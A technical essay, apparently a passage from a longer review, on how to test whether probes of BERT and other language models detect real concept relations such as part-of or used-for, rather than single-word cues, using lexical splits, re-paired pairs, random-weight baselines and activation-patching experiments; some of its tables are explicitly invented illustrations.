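In the BERT data, having an action as its second item may be enough to identify a pair as functional. *Assessing the Difficulty of Classifying ConceptNet Relations in a Multi-Label Classification Setting* (Becker, Staniek and colleagues, 2019) lists the typical phrase types for ConceptNet's 14 most frequent relations, five of which Gawin used.

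| Relation | Gawin's class | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsA | Taxonomic | noun phrase | noun phrase |
| HasA | Mereological | noun phrase | noun phrase |
| UsedFor | Functional | noun phrase | verb phrase |
| CapableOf | Functional | noun phrase | verb phrase |
| Causes | Functional | either | either |

Actual entries fit this pattern. One page of ConceptNet lists 73 links from a single contributor, 51 in relations that Gawin used. In all 37 UsedFor, CapableOf and Causes links, the second member describes an action or contains a verb, as in "a lathe, turn wood" and "a courtroom, holding a hearing". Among the other 14, which include "an oboe, an orchestral instrument" and "the sky, clouds", only "ticking" could be read as an action. Labelling a pair functional whenever its second member is an action would therefore classify 50 of the 51 correctly.

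That is a tiny sample from one person, with no PartOf, MadeOf or DistinctFrom links. The relations don't require this pattern either. *NegatER* (2020), a study of false statements in such databases, reports that UsedFor allows both noun phrases and verb phrases in either position. Causes links two events, and nouns such as "sweat" can name events too.

Nobody has measured how much of Gawin's result this cue explains, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If the rule identified every functional pair and the probe guessed between the other two classes, accuracy would be 67%. Reaching 79% would require getting about 68% of the taxonomic and mereological pairs right, perhaps by using other cues, such as a second member that names a material. But Gawin's probe found only 85% of the functional pairs. Either the rule is less reliable in that sample than in the 51 links, or the CLS embedding doesn't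 represent the cue clearly enough for the probe to use it fully.

### Running the tests

Four tests together would show whether a probe on concept pairs depends on single words.

1. Train one probe on the first member alone and another on the second member alone. BERT has to process each member without the other, because the CLS embedding of a pair already mixes the two.
2. Embed the two members separately, join the embeddings end to end and train a logistic regression probe on the result.
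3. Repeat the main analysis with a lexical split.
4. Exchange second members among the true test pairs of one relation, and count how many of the resulting false pairs the probe accepts.

A high one-word score suggests that the main probe may be relying on single words, but doesn't prove it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The full models mostly succeeded on examples where a classifier given only part of the input failed, so they did use the rest of the input even though the dataset contained shortcuts.

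The second test is a control based on Roller and Erk's derivation. A linear probe on separate embeddings can use every cue in either word but can't detect how the words fit together, so its score measures how much accuracy single words can provide. If the probe on joint CLS embeddings does much better, the extra accuracy may come from relational signal. But it may also come from better embeddings of single words, since the presence of "money" can help BERT disambiguate "bank".

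Lexical splits discard many pairs. If a researcher assigns 30% of the words to the test set, only 0.7² = 49% of pairs have two training words and 0.3² = 9% have two test words. Gawin's 3,600 pairs would shrink to about 1,764 for training and 324 for testing, and the standard deviation of chance accuracy would grow from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. A lexical split reduced the dataset in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. Repeating the split with different test words recovers some of the loss.

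Because ConceptNet contains phrases, splitting the data by word also requires deciding what counts as a word. Keeping "cross water" out of the test set helps little if "cross a river" is in it, but requiring that no word appear in both the training and test sets may leave hardly any pairs. Applying that requirement only to the main word of each phrase is a reasonable compromise.

*HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of graded hypernym judgements, recommends reporting results for both a random and a lexical split. The random split is a fair test of a tool, because knowing that "animal" is usually a hypernym is useful in practice. The lexical split is the relevant test for a claim that a model has learned relations.

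For the fourth test, it is better to exchange members within one of the nine original relations than within a merged class, because this keeps the phrase types the same. Some new pairs will be true by accident. For example, "wheel, car" and "engine, truck" become "wheel, truck" and "engine, car", which are both correct. Someone has to read the new pairs, because ConceptNet is incomplete and looking them up there won't catch every case. When Becker and colleagues proposed a random additional relation for each of 200 linked pairs, annotators judged that 18 of these relations held.

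Gawin's probe can't reject a pair, because it must choose one of three relations. It needs a fourth label, "no relation", with re-paired examples in the training data as well. Becker and colleagues included such a class, half of it re-paired and half reversed, so that their classifier couldn't succeed by learning word types. In the version with only this class added, their best classifier had an F1 of 0.59 on the class, compared with 0.68 on average. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) found that a classifier trained on negative examples misses many more of the true pairs.

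An invented dataset shows what to expect from each test. Each pair is labelled yes or no according to whether the first word names a part of what the second names, and half the pairs are labelled yes. The type of the second word predicts the correct label for 90% of pairs, and 80% of test pairs end in a word that also occurred in training. Four hypothetical probes each use different information, and guess when that information is missing.

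| Test | Remembers the usual label of each second word | Recognises the type of the second word | Has a separate rule for each known second word | Recognises the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random split | 82% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy, shuffled labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy, lexical split | 50% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Re-paired false pairs accepted | 82% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
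| Accuracy of a separate second-word baseline | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Label shuffling gives the same result for all four probes. The lexical split exposes the first and third, and re-pairing exposes the first and second. The baseline is the same in every column because it depends on the data and not on the probe.

A fifth kind of probe would pass the re-pairing test without identifying any particular relation. It can accept "wheel, car" and reject the re-paired "wheel, book" by detecting only whether the two words are related at all. Levy and colleagues found that plain cosine similarity beat every trained classifier on the WordNet data, where the false pairs were re-paired hypernyms, but scored only 0.20 on BLESS, where many false pairs were related in some other way. The test set therefore also needs pairs that share a topic and a word but differ in their relation, such as "wheel, car"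 and "taxi, car".

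## Testing whether the model learned the relation and uses it

A score well above the shuffled-label controls shows that a model's embeddings carry information about the labels. It doesn't show that training put the information there or that the model uses it. Shuffling labels can't test either claim, because it leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can test the first by randomising the model's weights and repeating the probe, and the second by editing its internal state and checking whether its output changes.

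### What survives random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about wheels or cars, but it still gives different inputs different embeddings. If most training pairs ending in "car" are mereological, a probe can learn to detect "car" in the random embeddings and predict "mereological" for new pairs that end in it.

Words are easy to recognise in high-dimensional space. Suppose each word has a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions. Any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, because the cosine between them averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. If 100 words usually end mereological pairs, a probe could use the sum of their vectors as its weights. Each of the 100 words would score about 1 and any other word about 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Training can find better weights than this sum.

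A randomly initialised BERT preserves the identity of whole words, and it also gives related embeddings to words that share a token and different embeddings to long and short inputs. A probe on these embeddings may therefore beat chance even under a lexical split.

### Three random baselines

The baselines differ in how much of the model they randomise, and those that randomise less are harder for the trained model to beat.

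| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One random vector per word | Which words occur | Similarities between words, shared word pieces and context |
| Random weights throughout | Which tokens occur, their order and number, and the way the architecture mixes them | Everything the model learned in training |
| Random layers above trained word embeddings | All of the above, and what training stored about each token | What the trained layers do with the tokens |

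If a model beats random vectors, its embeddings contain more than word identity. If it beats fully random weights, some of its score comes from training. The last baseline isolates the contribution of the trained layers, where a transformer combines the two members of a pair.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further options, such as partly trained versions of the model, which can show when in training the information appears. It also suggests randomly rotating the embeddings. Random rotation is useful for claims about single dimensions but not for most linear probes, which can undo it by rotating their weights.

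### Random vectors and biased relation datasets

Denaux and Gomez-Perez (2019), in *Assessing the Lexico-Semantic Relational Knowledge Captured by Word and Concept Embeddings*, used random vectors to find faulty datasets. They took relations from WordNet and from Sensigrafo, a commercial lexical database, and trained small neural networks to tell true word pairs from false ones. Where possible, they made the false pairs by re-pairing words from the true pairs. They then repeated the training with one random vector per word.

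To estimate chance performance, they also trained networks on pairs chosen at random. The F1 scores averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.12. They called a relation dataset biased if random vectors gave an average F1 outside the range from 0.16 to 0.65, about two standard deviations either side of that mean.

By this rule, 38 of 156 datasets were biased despite the re-pairing. In Sensigrafo, the rule flagged 19 of the 50 datasets that paired two words but only 3 of the 43 that paired a word with a specific concept. It flagged all five word-pair datasets that link a word to a category, such as "tort, law". Denaux and Gomez-Perez attribute this to these relations having few distinct second words. Re-pairing also works badly for these relations because swapping one "law" for another leaves the pair unchanged, so they had to take false pairs from elsewhere.

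The rule is lenient, since a dataset passes even if random vectors reach an F1 of 0.64. A further test compared the real embeddings with random vectors on the same dataset. In 46.5% of all cases, the dataset passed the bias test but the real embeddings did no better than random vectors. The real embeddings were clearly better in only about 24%. "Relation Geometry" similarly subtracted the scores of random vectors from its results.

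### Random vectors for the relations themselves

A relation can have a vector of its own, separate from the vectors of the words it links. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied a finding by Hernandez and others that, for many relations, a simple formula takes a model from subject to object:

object ≈ W × subject + b,

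where "subject" and "object" are embeddings, and W and b are a table and a list of numbers specific to the relation. For "city in country", the formula should turn the embedding of "Paris" into one from which the model produces "France".

They trained a single compact network to generate the table for any relation from that relation's vector. On arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", the tables it produced for relations absent from its training gave the right answer 96% of the time. When they replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network still memorised its training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out pairs of numbers fell sharply. A random vector is enough to identify a relation the network has trained on, but it contains no information about how "plus 6" resembles "plus 7". When they randomised the subject and object vectors instead, small networks couldn't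 even memorise the training examples.

In the same paper, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation, a test that would suit concept pairs. The formulas for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were practically interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. The formula for a word's first letter also worked well on superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective. They conclude that most of these formulas extract a broad property, such as a country or a gender, and not a specific relation. Testing each formula only on held-out examples of its own relation would not have shown this.

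### Sentiment, parts of speech and place names

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with random ones in three experiments. For each layer, it trains a probe on the real model and on 100 randomised copies, then computes a p-value as in a label-shuffle test, using the randomised copies instead of shuffled labels.

In the first experiment, a linear probe classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the average of BERT's token embeddings. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. If the significance threshold was the usual 0.05, at least five of the 100 random copies matched or beat each trained layer.

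This makes sense for a task in which single words such as "awful" reveal much of the answer. Averaging a random network's token vectors produces roughly a list of the words in the sentence, and a probe can learn which words are positive from its own training data. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a clear difference between it and the random copies.

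The part-of-speech probes used 500 sentences of news text. Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random networks measures how much the trained model adds.

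The last experiment kept Pythia-160M's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score here is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains.

The word embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to represent location beyond what its word embeddings contain.

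The difference of 25 standard deviations does not mean the effect is large. The paper describes the improvement over random layers as slight, and it amounts to 25 standard deviations only because the random copies hardly differ from one another. Random layers also damage the information that passes through them. A trained layer that only copied the word embeddings would keep their R² of 0.45 and beat the random layers' 0.38 without adding any information. Researchers who claim that the trained layers add information should therefore also compare them directly with the word embeddings.

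### Facts from an untrained model

The 17% and 21% baselines on LAMA that Kalo and Fichtel cite come from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. They developed a method that trains a few vectors to replace the words of a question. BERT gave the right answer for 31.1% of the facts in LAMA with hand-written questions and 48.6% with the trained vectors.

BERT may have stored many facts that badly worded questions failed to draw out, but the vectors could also have learned to predict answers from their training data, which had about 800 facts for each relation. Facts about some people and companies help predict facts about others. A simple word-counting classifier with no language model got 24.6% right. It could learn that the Chevrolet Impala is made by Chevrolet, and that any organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Its accuracy was about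 60% on those two relations, manufacturer and membership.

Zhong and colleagues then trained question vectors for a BERT with entirely random weights. This network has no facts to recall, so any correct answer must come from the training examples, and the method still got a fair number right. In another control, they randomised only the word embeddings and kept the trained layers, the reverse of the Pythia experiment. They warn that random networks are harder to optimise, so a low score may understate how much a method can learn from its training data, and so they also fine-tuned a random BERT in full.

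They called the test facts that a random control could predict "easy" and the rest "hard". Their method beat earlier ones on both sets, which suggests that it was better both at learning from the training data and at getting facts out of BERT.

The same sorting would work for concept pairs. But with three equally common labels, a probe on a random network gets a third of the pairs right by luck, so it would be safer to train probes on ten random networks and count a pair as easy only if most of the probes get it right.

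### Random baselines for the BERT study

Gawin reports no random-weight baseline, so we don't know how much of the frozen model's 79% depends on BERT's training. Running one would take little compute, because only the probes need training and each of 100 random copies of BERT would process 3,600 short inputs. The results might look like these invented ones.

| Source of the embeddings | Accuracy |
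|---|---|
| Trained BERT, shuffled labels | 33% |
| Random weights throughout | 54% |
| Random layers above trained word embeddings | 71% |
| Trained BERT | 79% |

With these figures, 21 of the 46 points above chance would need only the tokens and how many there are. Another 17 would come from information in the word embeddings, such as that "cut" and "sweep" are both actions. The trained layers would account for the last 8, or somewhat less if the random layers had damaged the information from the embeddings.

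Those last points would be the most promising place to look for relational signal, but trained layers also improve the embeddings of single words. Beating every random baseline shows that training contributed to the score, but the tests for single-word cues are still needed to find out what it contributed.

### Information that the model ignores

A probe can also read information that has no effect on the model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example. If every training sentence is in the present tense, for instance, tense can't help the model with its task. Probes could still predict such properties from the models' embeddings.

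Early attempts to test directly whether a model uses a property gave conflicting results. Belinkov reports that in 2018 Giulianelli and others adjusted a language model's internal states in the direction favoured by a probe for singular and plural. The model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so it evidently used that information. In 2021, Elazar and others trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction the probe used, and repeated this until probes could detect little of the property. Removing a property that probes could predict well did not always do much harm to the model's predictions.

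Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better probe scores are also better at grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. They also ran the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

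None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy. Of 13 areas of grammar, the only one with a significant link was the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even that link may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity, which has nothing to do with sentence structure, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

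They also checked, for single sentences from four of the hardest tests, whether the probe found the relevant link and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four tests, for most models, the two results disagreed in 40% to 60% of cases, around the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses. This happened even though a model would seem to need the link between a verb and its subject to choose between "are" and "is".

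Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests, but their comparison between models doesn't support so strong a claim. The reported fit for their standard probe implies a correlation of about 0.28 between probe score and overall accuracy. With only 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The sentence-level mismatch is better evidence. Neither result shows that the models ignore grammatical structure, because the study changed nothing inside them. The models may use that structure in a form that these probes don't measure. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of this field, likewise finds limited understanding of how models use such representations in later computation.

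### Changing a relation inside the model

To show that a model uses a relation, a researcher has to change the information about that relation and observe the model's own output. Diera and Scherp changed the information but observed only a probe's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each relation, they removed or inserted the features with the most weight in that relation's probe, then checked whether the probe's answer changed. In Llama 3.1 it reliably did. For hypernymy, inserting features was effective but removing them was not, which suggests that the model encodes the relation in several places. Some effect on the probe was to be expected, since they used its weights to choose the features. They state that they make no claim about the words the model would produce.

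*Relation Before Entity*, by a different Agarwal (2026), measured the model's answers. It used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another.

1. Give the model the prompt "The official language of France is" and save its internal state for the last token at some layer.
2. Give it "The capital of France is", which it would normally complete with "Paris".
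3. At the same layer, replace the last token's state with the saved one and let the model continue.

If the model now answers "French", the saved state was enough to change which relation the model applied. This often worked in the middle layers of all four models tested. Replacing the state with one from "The capital of Japan is" produced "Tokyo" only in much later layers.

The saved state might already contain the answer "French", in which case the patch copied an answer rather than a relation to produce the result so far. Agarwal tested this by taking the state from "The official language of Japan is". The model should say "Japanese" if the patch copies an answer, and "French" if it transfers the relation, because the model would then apply "official language" to France.

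| Model | Layers | Relation patch starts to work | Country patch starts to work | Relation transferred | Answer copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 | 82% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 | 81% | 0% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 | 86% | 11% |

The third and fourth columns give the first layer where a patch succeeded more than 40% of the time and did so again at the next layer tested. They combine results for several kinds of prompt, including past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols, so "country" stands for whatever item the prompt asks about. The last two columns come from the layer where the transfer worked best.

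"French" appears nowhere in the saved run about Japan, and the prompt about France doesn't ask for a language, so the model can produce it only by combining the relation from the Japan run with the country from the France run. A probe score could not show that the model does this. Other controls support the finding, since replacing the saved state with random noise produced such answers less than 1% of the time, and replacing it with states from unrelated prompts did so at most 3% of the time.

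Agarwal also found that information about the country is present at the country's name before it takes effect at the end of the prompt. In early layers, replacing the state at the word "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer to "Tokyo" at least 90% of the time, while replacing the last token's state almost never did. In late layers the pattern reversed. A probe might still find the country at the word "France" in those layers, but replacing the state there had almost no effect on the answer.

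### Limits of interventions

These experiments concern a different kind of relation from Gawin's. Their prompts name the relation and one of its members, and the model supplies the other, whereas "wheel, car" gives both members without naming the relation. A model could follow an instruction to name a country's language without representing how two given words are related.

The patched state may also encode something broader than the relation. Capitals are cities and official languages are languages, so the state could encode only "answer with a language". The interchangeable formulas that Christ and colleagues found make this plausible. A stricter test would patch between two relations with the same kind of answer, such as a country's capital and its largest city, using only countries where the two differ.

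Patching replaces the entire state of the last token, so it doesn't identify which part of the state matters. Agarwal narrowed this down by adding a single direction, the average difference between prompts for two relations. In the middle layers, this changed the relation 62% to 77% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for random directions. The prompts were simple, with only 12 to 33 items of each kind, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters.

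Negative results are harder to interpret, because networks often have several routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input is either 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting one component to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who deleted one component at a time would therefore conclude that the network used neither. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, so inserting information can reveal a route that deleting it would miss, but it doesn't show that the route is the only one.

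An intervention can also succeed by acting on something other than the relation's meaning. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) edited the model's state after it had read a question, just before it answered, and the edits steered answers in new contexts. But the state identified facts by the order in which the text mentioned them. Suppose a text names Ann's boss and then her sister. A question about the sister would put the model in a state that represents something like "the second fact", and the model would then get the name from the text. In a text that mentions the boss second, an edit that produces that state should pick out the boss.

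Gawin's frozen BERT predicts a missing word from the embedding at the gap, not from the last layer's CLS embedding. If Gawin's probe used that CLS embedding, the information it found could not have affected the words BERT predicts. After fine-tuning, the new classification layer works directly from the CLS embedding, so the model does use the information there, but that information may be a single-word cue rather than the relation.

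An intervention on frozen BERT therefore has to target an earlier layer or the gap itself. A researcher could train a probe on the embeddings of bare concept pairs such as "wheel, car" to find the direction that separates mereological pairs from taxonomic ones. BERT would then fill the gap in "A wheel is a ___ of a car", where "part" and "kind" are both grammatical. If shifting the internal states along the probe's direction makes "kind" more probable and "part" less probable, and equally large shifts in random directions don't, BERT's predictions depend on something the probe found. The researcher would still need re-paired examples and a lexical split to tell whether it is the relation.
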